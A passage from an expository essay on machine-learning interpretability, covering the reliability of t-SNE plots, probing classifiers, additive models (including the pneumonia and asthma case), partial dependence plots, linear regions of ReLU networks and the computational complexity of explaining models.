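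Linderman and Steinerberger also infer that if the data are clustered and t-SNE shows k clusters under strong exaggeration, the data must contain exactly k clusters. This is compatible with Bergam and colleagues' result because the two papers define clusters differently. Linderman and Steinerberger define them by the probabilities pᵢⱼ, which are the same for a real dataset and its impostor, while Bergam and colleagues measure them by distance. So a plot can be good evidence that groups exist, as defined by pᵢⱼ, even if it is poor evidence of how far apart they are.

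Such a plot can also separate two groups correctly but scramble the points inside them. Li and Mossel removed a band around the middle of their 20-dimensional sphere, leaving two caps. t-SNE drew the caps as two clusters, but the points' positions within each cluster were almost unrelated to their original positions on the sphere.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists, who use these plots to look for types of cell, have argued about them most sharply. In the full data, each cell is a point whose coordinates are the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. For t-SNE and the similar method UMAP, the average dissimilarity was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours.

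Chari and Pachter wrote a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses".

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They instead tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the plot. Accuracy was over 90% on the t-SNE and UMAP plots, and less than 62% on the elephant and PCA plots. Neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP plots were thus mostly of the right type, but fewer than 40% of the neighbours on any of the plots were true nearest neighbours.

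This is a good answer to the claim that t-SNE is as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped plot. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have biased the test, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated cells of known type and got the same result. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should calculate anything from them, but they disagree about whether a plot is a good place to start. Lause and colleagues would use one to form hypotheses and then test these in the full data, while Chari and Pachter think it mainly helps people find what they expected. Using plots to form hypotheses seems reasonable for word vectors, provided that people then test them, because a list of nearest neighbours takes seconds to produce.

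### A faithful picture of something the model ignores

Even a plot that distorts nothing doesn't show how the model uses its vectors. Suppose each word has a vector of two numbers, where the first measures sentiment and the second is 10 for food words and 0 for all others. A two-dimensional plot shows these vectors exactly, and its most obvious feature is the gap between food words and the rest. If a review classifier gives the first number a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 0, that gap has no effect on its output.

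Researchers often go beyond plots and train a second model to predict a property of a word from its vector, as Musil did with parts of speech. If the predictions are accurate, they conclude that the vectors contain knowledge of that property. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this inference in *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), using the input vectors of BERT, a language model from Google. They took lists of features people had given for 541 nouns, such as "is a bird" for "raven", and scored the ten features the second model ranked highest for each noun. The score combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true features found.

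| What the second model had to predict | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The features people gave | 0.25 |
| The same, with categories such as "bird" swapped at random | 0.23 |
| Random features, as many per noun as in the real list | 0.10 |
| Random numbers for every feature | 0.01 |

Random features should be impossible to predict from a word's meaning, but the model did much better on them than on random numbers. The same method scored only 0.27 when predicting the real list from itself. With a ceiling that low, we can infer little from a score of 0.25 about how much the vectors contain.

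In another dataset, people had rated 534 words on scales such as brightness. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, the correlation was still 0.71. A model can probably do well on these meaningless ratings by predicting much the same ranking for every word.

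The experiments give reason not to treat an accuracy figure as proof without a comparison on nonsense features, but they don't show that the vectors lack semantic information. The real features still scored well above the random ones, and swapping the categories could not lower the score much, because only a few of a noun's 13 or so features are categories. Herasimchyk and colleagues also found that predictions for real features preserved more of the similarities between words than predictions for random ones did.

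Even a perfect score would not show whether BERT uses the property. Testing that requires changing the vectors along the relevant direction and checking whether the model's output changes. In the review classifier, moving every food word from 10 to 0 would change the plot completely without changing any review's classification.

### Checking a plot

A reader who has the vectors can test most of what a plot suggests:

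- **Neighbours.** List the nearest words in the full space for any point of interest, and count how many of them are also nearest on the plot.
- **Clusters.** Compare the distances within and between the supposed clusters in the full space. In the vocabulary with the added constant, this would reveal distances of 10.05 and 10.44 behind a wide gap.
- **Settings.** Run t-SNE again with other perplexities and starting positions. According to the tutorial *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, the number of clusters can differ strongly with the perplexity. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from a PCA plot, which helps to preserve the large-scale arrangement.
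- **Chance.** Shuffle each coordinate separately across the words and plot the result. If similar islands appear, the original ones mean little.
- **Outliers.** Look for them in the original distances or on a PCA plot, since t-SNE tends to hide them.

Some software automates part of this work. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) presents a method for detecting unreliable plots and choosing better settings. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a tool that shows where a plot distorts distances.

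Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if they share a step. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups, to confirm each other, because t-SNE's opening phase can behave like spectral clustering. Chari and Pachter note that common software for cell data uses the same graph of nearest neighbours to find the clusters and to draw the plot. If that graph is wrong, the colours that mark the clusters will still match the groups of points on the plot.

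## What does it take to grasp the relation between inputs and outputs?

Even a perfect plot of word vectors doesn't show how a classifier gets from a review to a verdict. To know that, a person has to understand the predictor function, which maps inputs to outputs. Räz calls the degree to which someone understands this function the model's functional interpretability. The term concerns the whole function, so an explanation of a single verdict isn't enough. It also doesn't depend on accuracy, since a person can fully understand a function that misclassifies most reviews.

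Räz relates the idea to work by Zednik and Creel. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, separates the question of what a system does from the questions of why and how it does it. For a program that rates loan applicants, answering the "what" question means specifying the risk score for any combination of income, date of birth and address. The "why" question is about how these scores correspond to facts about the applicants. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, defines functional transparency as knowledge of the algorithm a system runs, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. This is slightly more than Räz requires, because different algorithms can compute the same function, as when two programs sort a list of names by different methods but always return the same list.

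### Why a complete table is not enough

A complete table of inputs and outputs would answer Zednik's "what" question, taken literally. Suppose a model's only inputs are whether each of 20 words occurs in a review. The table would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of rows would have more than 3,000 digits. Even with 20 words, a reader would have to compare 524,288 pairs of rows to find out whether "dull" ever raises the score. With a linear model, the reader would only need to look at one weight.

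Räz takes two tests of understanding from the philosophy of science. The first is whether a person can reason about the function and infer how the output would change if an input changed. The second is whether they can foresee its general behaviour without calculating. Someone with the table passes the first test in a sense, because they can look up the rows before and after a change. They fail the second, because even after reading a thousand rows they have no idea what the next one contains.

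Räz adds that understanding must be something people can teach and check, so a feeling of understanding doesn't count. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a user expects a system to behave and how it behaves, which suggests a way to check understanding.

### Linear models and small trees

People grasp a linear model through its form, starting from single weights and building up to the whole function.

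A decision tree requires the opposite approach. This small tree estimates the probability that a film review is favourable:

| Does "dull" occur? | Next question | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does "excellent" occur? | Yes | 0.80 |
| No | Does "excellent" occur? | No | 0.45 |
| Yes | Does "not" occur? | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | Does "not" occur? | No | 0.21 |

The tree divides all possible reviews into four regions and gives every review in a region the same score. As a formula,

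f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x is in Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a region, cᵢ is its score, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A common training method, CART, tries every feature and every cut-off and keeps the split that most reduces the error. It repeats this within each part, then removes splits that add too little accuracy to justify their complexity.

A reader has to see the whole partition first, because they can't infer the function's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. In this tree, "excellent" raises the score of a review without "dull" but doesn't change the score of a review with it. But the tree uses only these three words, so it would be just as easy to understand if the vocabulary had 10,000 words.

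Large trees are harder to grasp as a whole. A tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite set of examples perfectly, however complicated the pattern. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, give decision trees four stars out of four for how easily one can understand a single prediction, but only two and a half for the model as a whole. The ratings are their own judgments, but the difference makes sense because a tree with ten binary splits on every path has 1,024 regions, and a single prediction involves only one of them.

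Trees also need many regions to approximate a relation that a linear model represents simply. Suppose apartments cost $1,000 per square foot. A tree needs 20 regions to stay within $25,000 of the right price for every size from 500 to 1,500 square feet.

Räz considered whether linear models and small trees are easy to grasp because they share a mathematical property. He found none that would explain it, since small trees generally aren't linear, smooth or even continuous. The only functions that belong to both families are the constant ones, which give the same output for every input.

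### One curve per feature

An additive model replaces the straight lines of a linear model with curves:

f(x) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If the model predicts a probability, the sum is usually in log-odds, as in logistic regression. One way to train such a model is to fit each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and to repeat this until the curves stop changing.

Changing one feature has the same effect on the sum whatever values the other features have, so a reader can study each curve on its own plot. But the effect of a change now depends on the feature's starting value. An extra year of age may make no difference at 30 and a large one at 75, so a reader has to remember a shape for each feature instead of a number. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest that curves are easier to understand if they are few, smooth, and only rise or only fall where experts expect that. For instance,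 a bank could require that the predicted risk of default never rises as a borrower's credit score improves.

### Adding pairs

An additive model still can't handle "not dull", because it can only add the two words' negative effects. The remedy is a pairwise term, an extra amount that the model adds only when both words occur. In the three-word model of film reviews, a term of +2.1 would do:

| Words in the review | Sum | Log-odds | Probability of "favourable" |
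|---|---|---|---|
| "not dull", without the pairwise term | −0.2 − 0.4 − 1.1 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| "not dull", with the pairwise term | −0.2 − 0.4 − 1.1 + 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The model now classifies the review correctly, but the weight of −0.4 on "not" no longer describes the word's effect. "Not" lowers the log-odds by 0.4 in a review without "dull" but raises them by 1.7 in a review with it. The new term also causes new mistakes. If a reviewer writes that the acting was not good and the plot was dull, the model still adds 2.1 to the log-odds because the review contains both words.

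With 10,000 words as features, a model could have about 50 million pairwise terms and 167 billion three-way terms. Nobody could read that many, so a usable model has to leave almost all of them out. A reader can view a pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the term's value. Sudjianto and Zhang note that terms with more than two features are generally hard to interpret because people live in a three-dimensional world.

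The way a function is written also affects how easy it is to grasp. Räz's example is MARS, a training method that builds a function from hinge-shaped pieces such as max(0, x − t), which stay at zero up to a threshold t and then rise in a straight line. MARS multiplies some pieces together and adds terms in whatever order most reduces the error, so the resulting list is hard to follow. Regrouping the terms makes the function much easier to follow without changing it. If the terms involving only age are listed together, followed by those that combine age with blood pressure, a reader can see which features interact and plot each group.

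### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for readable curves is the model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but another system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

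Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, yet the pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower death rate. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the project's doctors concluded that this pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately, some perhaps straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Faster and more aggressive treatment lowered their death rate.

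The project's members decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the networks' handling of asthma, such as removing that feature, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

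Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained an additive model, then ranked all 1,035 pairs of features by how well each accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. On this dataset, their readable model scored 0.858 and was no less accurate than a more complicated random forest, which averages many trees and scored 0.846. Logistic regression scored 0.843.

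The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a plot that anyone could look up. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which no one had noticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for age is flat up to 50, at a score of −0.27, and reaches +0.35 at 86. That difference of 0.62 makes the odds of death for an 86-year-old nearly twice those of a 50-year-old who is otherwise the same, leaving aside the pairwise terms. One of those terms combines age with cancer, and among patients with cancer it adds most to the risk of the youngest.

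The plots showed what the model did with asthma, but the explanation came from doctors who knew how hospitals treat such patients. The age curve jumps at about 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues speculate that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but say that either jump could also result from overfitting or from correlation with some other variable. The heart rate curve is nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the dataset has no recorded values in that range because the hospitals entered normal heart rates as 0. The plot correctly shows what the model would predict for a heart rate of 80, but no data support that prediction.

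The plots also don't show whether the asthma term is a fault, because that depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients do with the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would do without that care.

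One can easily delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and one can't tell from the data how much asthma should raise the risk, because the hospitals gave asthma patients extra care. Some of the pattern may also remain in other terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease.

Someone could also find the asthma pattern in a neural network by switching the feature on and off and comparing the predictions, but they would first have to think of asthma. With the plots, a doctor who looks through all 56 terms may notice a problem that nobody suspected. This advantage shrinks as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and for each of three patients they presented only the six terms that contributed most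 to that patient's risk.

### How well practitioners read the curves

Caruana and colleagues knew their method well and worked with medical experts. Other people learn less from such plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues studied data scientists who were using a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted errors in the data, such as changing the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in the age curve. Only four of the 11 people they observed noticed anything wrong. One participant wrote that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and that this "makes sense".

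That participant read the function correctly, since the model did give 38-year-olds a higher score, but mistakenly accepted the spike as a fact about incomes. Functional interpretability, as Räz defines it, doesn't prevent this mistake.

A survey of 197 data scientists by Kaur and colleagues also found problems with reading the function. Half of the participants used an additive model and half used SHAP, a method for explaining models after training. Those with the additive model answered more questions about their plots correctly. But when asked what the vertical axis of a single-feature plot stood for, only 1.9% of participants across both groups described it accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. About 43% repeated the axis title, and 47.6% didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know what the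 axis measures can see that a curve rises but can't judge how much the rise matters.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) got an even less favourable result in a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
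| Additive model with plots | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| Additive model with an interactive dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with plots scored barely above that. Kaur and colleagues think that the plots led people to settle for the first plausible answer, which fits the difference in time. But this means the experiment doesn't measure how well people would read the plots if they spent 20 minutes on them. The group without a tool also used about twice as many hints as the group with static plots, and at least one of those hints contained a chart like the ones the other groups had. The results are therefore better evidence that people rushed than that they couldn't read the curves.

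### How partial dependence plots hide interactions

Kaur and colleagues also describe a mistake that comes from relying on a general trend. A model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Changing the age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, because this passenger travelled first class. Someone who relies on the trend that older passengers were generally less likely to survive might expect it to.

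The trend in this example comes from a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To draw one for age, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. For a value v, the height of the curve is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

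where zᵢ stands for the other features of person i, and n is the number of people. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model.

Averaging loses nothing when the model is additive, because the other features contribute the same average at every v. The plot is then the model's curve for that feature, shifted up or down by a constant. When features interact, opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

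The film-review model with the pairwise term is an example. Suppose that, of 21 reviews, none contains "excellent" and four contain "dull".

| Reviews | Log-odds without "not" | Log-odds with "not" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 without "dull" | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 with "dull" | −1.3 | 0.4 | +1.7 |
| **Average of all 21** | **−0.41** | **−0.41** | **0** |

The word "not" changes the model's score for every review, and in the four with "dull" it reverses the verdict. Its partial dependence plot is still a flat line, as if the model ignored the word, because these effects average to zero across the 21 reviews. That average also depends on the sample. If "dull" occurred in ten of the reviews, the average effect would be +0.6 for the same model.

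Drawing a separate line for each review would reveal the problem, because 17 lines would slope down and four would slope up. The analyst can also plot two features together, but has to know which two to choose. Another weakness is that the method can create impossible cases. Setting everyone's age to 20 turns people who have been retired for ten years into 20-year-old retirees, and the average then includes the model's predictions for them.

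### Four dimensions that trade off

Räz identifies four things that affect how well a person can grasp a function: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far each input's effect departs from a straight line, and how much the inputs interact. Other things being equal, less of each is better. But a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Model | Inputs | Size | Effect of one input | Interactions |
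|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 10,000 | 10,000 weights | Straight line | None |
| Small tree for film reviews | 10,000 | 4 regions | Step | "Dull" with each of two words |
| Pneumonia model | 46 | 56 terms | Curve | 10 pairs |
| Hospital readmission model | 3,956 | 4,456 terms | Curve | 500 pairs |

The pneumonia model is clearly easier to grasp than the readmission model, which is worse on three dimensions and no better on the fourth. The pneumonia model is harder to compare with the word-based regression, because it has far fewer inputs and terms, but the regression has simpler effects and no interactions. Räz argues that such trade-offs make it hard to give each model a single degree of interpretability.

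Choosing a type of model often means choosing between these kinds of simplicity. An additive model allows almost any curve but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from simple pieces. MARS also penalises complexity with a score that adds the number of terms and thresholds. According to Räz, no theory determines how much each should count, so the analyst has to make a practical choice.

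Simpler shapes can also make a model less accurate. When Caruana and colleagues fitted smoother curves to the pneumonia data, the jumps in the age curve disappeared, and accuracy fell to nearly that of logistic regression. They think at least some of the lost detail was real.

Counting interactions isn't a reliable guide either. A rule that approves a loan only if the applicant meets five conditions is a five-way interaction, because each condition matters only if the applicant meets the other four. Yet the rule is easy to understand, and a small tree can express it. The interactions in a deep network have no such simple form, and Räz places these networks at the least interpretable end of all four dimensions.

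## Why do deep networks resist such a description?

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can write out its complete formula and calculate its output for any input, but they usually can't say in general terms what the formula does. This problem appears even in a network with two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output).

Suppose x₁ is 1 if "not" occurs in a film review and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ is the same for "dull". The network computes

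h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

where y = 1 marks the review as a complaint. A unit that outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z is a ReLU, and a network built from such units is a ReLU network.

| Words in the review | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "dull" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not dull" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

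The output is 1 when a review contains exactly one of the words "not" and "dull". Adding "not" raises the output by 1 if "dull" is absent and lowers it by 1 if "dull" is present, so the effect of x₁, the input for "not", has no fixed direction.

Very different weights can give the same outputs. With g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = g₁ + g₂, the last column of the table stays the same, but "not" now has a weight of 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Someone comparing the two sets of weights would have to work through the cases to see that the networks agree.

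"Exactly one of the two words" is a short and complete description of this network for yes-or-no inputs. But to find it, a person has to fill in the table and notice the pattern, which isn't practical with many more words. For larger networks, it might be better to use the structure of the formula.

### A patchwork of linear models

A ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. If x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers and s is their sum, the two-unit network has three such pieces:

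| Value of s | Units that are on | Output | Weight on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | h₁ | s | 1 |
| Above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2 − s | −1 |

To get the weight on an input in any piece, one multiplies the weights along each path from that input to the output through units that are on, then adds the products. When both units are on, x₁ has a path through h₁ with product 1 × 1 and a path through h₂ with product 1 × (−2), so its weight is −1.

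Within a piece, a person can therefore read a ReLU network the same way as a linear regression. This would describe the whole network well if it had only a few pieces.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how many pieces are possible. Since each of N hidden units is either on or off, there can't be more than 2^N. With one hidden layer and few inputs, the limit is much lower. If there are two inputs, each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane. The kth line can cross the k − 1 earlier ones, which divide it into k segments, and each segment splits one region in two. Twenty units therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 pieces, although 2²⁰ is over a million. For n units and d inputs, the maximum is

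C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n units.

Additional layers can multiply the number of pieces. As s goes from 0 to 2, the output of the two-unit network rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If another layer doubles this output and applies the same formula to it, the result rises and falls twice. A third layer makes it rise and fall four times. Ten such layers, with 20 hidden units in total, produce an output with 1,024 pieces between s = 0 and s = 2, while a single layer of 20 units with s as its only input could produce at most 21.

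Montúfar and colleagues compare the layers of a deep network to folds. A layer can map several parts of the input space to the same values, so whatever later layers do applies to all of those parts, just as one cut through folded paper leaves several holes. They prove that a network with two inputs and L layers of 10 units can have at least 25^(L−1) × 56 linear pieces.

| Layers of 10 units | Pieces the network can have | Maximum with the same units in one layer |
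|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | at least 1,400 | 211 |
| 3 | at least 35,000 | 466 |
| 5 | at least 22 million | 1,276 |
| 10 | at least 214 trillion | 5,051 |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) shows that the number of pieces can also grow exponentially with depth in transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

A function with many pieces can still be easy to describe. The zigzag with 1,024 pieces is so regular that one sentence is enough to describe it. Montúfar and colleagues also note that functions built by folding are somewhat rigid because they repeat the same pattern. But nobody has reason to expect such a regular pattern in a network trained on film reviews.

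### How many pieces networks have in practice

Networks usually have far fewer pieces than the maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. They proved an upper limit on the average number of pieces in a given volume of input space, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of layers. Over the whole input space, they expect a network with N units and d inputs to have about N^d/d! pieces when N is much larger than d, the same as a single-layer network.

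One of Hanin and Rolnick's networks had two inputs and three layers of 32 units. By the formula of Montúfar and colleagues, such a network can have more than 34 million pieces, but Hanin and Rolnick predicted 96²/2, or 4,608. Before training, the networks had about as many pieces as they predicted. They then trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra pieces should help, but the number of pieces rose only by a small factor.

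A unit in a late layer creates many pieces only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times as the input changes. This requires either very steep slopes or slopes that fit together precisely, as in the zigzag. Random weights rarely give such slopes, and training doesn't seem to produce them easily.

Even so, the list of pieces would be longer than the network itself, which has only 2,241 weights and constants. Each of the 4,608 pieces needs two weights and a constant, so the list would contain 13,824 numbers, plus those needed to specify the pieces' boundaries.

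The list gets much longer with more inputs. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks with 96 units on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. They counted about 96 pieces along a typical line from a blank image through a digit, but didn't count the pieces in the full space. If all 96 units were in one layer, random weights would give 2⁹⁶ pieces, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so "surprisingly few" means few only in comparison with the maximum for deep networks.

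No one can simply count the pieces of a large network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exact counting is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer, and that approximate counting is also hard with two or more. They also note that researchers define a piece in several ways that aren't equivalent.

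### Pixels and imperceptible changes

In a network that classifies images, each piece has a weight for every pixel. As with the linear digit classifier, a viewer can make sense of these weights only as a picture. The linear classifier needs one picture per digit, but a deep network may need a different one for each piece. This explains why, as Lipton warned, changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. For the score of a ReLU network, the map is the set of weights for the current piece. It stays the same until some unit switches on or off, and then it can change abruptly.

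Adversarial examples show that a network doesn't always treat similar images similarly. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. Lipton cites work from 2013 in which Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers misclassify pictures by changing them so little that people couldn't see the difference. He points out that this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because the same networks do well on new, unaltered images. Someone who has watched a network classify thousands of images correctly can therefore still be wrong about what it will do with an image that looks identical to one of them.

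However, linear models also have adversarial examples, so the number of pieces can't be the only cause. Suppose a logistic regression takes 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the log-odds reduces them by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.92, because the small effects add up. If the probability was 0.95, it falls to 0.27.

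Anyone with a linear model's weights can calculate in advance how much altering an image's pixels could shift the log-odds. The largest possible shift is the maximum change allowed per pixel times the sum of the absolute weights, and it is the same for every image, ignoring the limits on pixel brightness. No formula this simple gives the exact answer for a deep network.

People also exploit models whose weights are easy to understand. Lipton's example is credit scoring, where FICO trains logistic regression models and cites interpretability as a reason. One feature is the borrower's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve it by requesting higher credit limits without spending more, which doesn't make them more able to repay a loan.

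### Questions that are hard for a computer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried to make the comparison between types of model precise. They asked how much work a computer needs to answer certain questions about a model, and called one type of model more interpretable than another if the answers take less work. Their models have only yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They mainly studied three questions:

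- **Minimum change.** Can changing at most k inputs reverse the verdict?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Are there k or fewer inputs whose present values guarantee the verdict, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting completions.** If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a positive verdict?

The three-word logistic regression has a constant of −0.2 and weights of 1.6 for "excellent", −1.1 for "dull" and −0.4 for "not". If its features are whether each word occurs, a review that contains only "excellent" has log-odds of 1.4, so the verdict is favourable. Removing "excellent" reverses the verdict, so the minimum change is one word. The minimum sufficient reason has two parts, the presence of "excellent" and the absence of "dull", which together guarantee a favourable verdict. The presence of "excellent" alone isn't sufficient, because adding both other words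 lowers the log-odds to −0.1, but the other three combinations of those two words give a favourable verdict.

For a linear model, a computer can answer the first two questions quickly by sorting, even with thousands of words. In this review, the presence of "excellent" supports the verdict by 1.6, the absence of "dull" by 1.1 and the absence of "not" by 0.4. To find the minimum change, the computer reverses the strongest support first and continues down the list until the verdict changes. To find the minimum sufficient reason, it keeps the strongest supports and checks whether the verdict stays the same when the others take their worst values.

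The obvious method for a network is to try every combination of input values, but 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that a much better general method probably doesn't exist. The table gives their results for perceptrons (linear models with a yes-or-no output), decision diagrams and multilayer ReLU networks. A decision diagram here is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, provided no path tests the same input twice.

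| Question | Perceptrons | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no one knows a polynomial method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, the computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. #P-complete problems require counting solutions and are probably harder still. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even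 for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

Deep networks resist such a description because ReLUs can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". By combining such units, one can build a network that computes any logical formula. For example, a network could take in a completed Sudoku grid and output 1 only if the grid obeys the rules and matches the printed clues. All its weights would be visible and have a clear purpose, but finding out whether it ever outputs 1 would mean determining whether the puzzle has a solution.

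Deeper networks also seem harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change to an input that would change the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on an unproven technical assumption and on a limit to the number of digits in each weight.

### Why this doesn't give a simple ranking

According to the table, no question is easier for networks than for perceptrons or decision diagrams. But the table doesn't rank perceptrons against decision diagrams, and counting completions is in the same class for networks and perceptrons.

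Counting is hard for a perceptron because it requires finding how many combinations of weights add up to at least a certain total. This is a version of the knapsack problem, where one counts the sets of objects that fit within a weight limit. A method that is fast for small whole-number weights can become impractical if the weights have many digits. An approximate count would be enough for most practical purposes, and there is a fast way to get one for perceptrons, but probably not for multilayer networks.

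Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. The path that a review takes through a tree already gives a sufficient reason, but the shortest one is hard to find and may not lie on any single path. In the small tree for film reviews, a review containing "excellent" is favourable if "dull" is absent, and a review containing "not" is favourable if "dull" is present. So "excellent" and "not" together guarantee a favourable verdict whether or not "dull" occurs, although no path tests for both "excellent" and "not".

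*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems with other models considered transparent, such as sets and ordered lists of if-then rules. Some explanations are harder to compute for sets of rules than for trees, even though each rule is easy to read. But certain problems become manageable if the explanation or the model is small.

### The whole model, several models and realistic inputs

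The questions in the table are about single verdicts. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extends them to the whole model. It defines a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values determine the verdict in every case. The smallest such set contains exactly the inputs that can ever affect the verdict.

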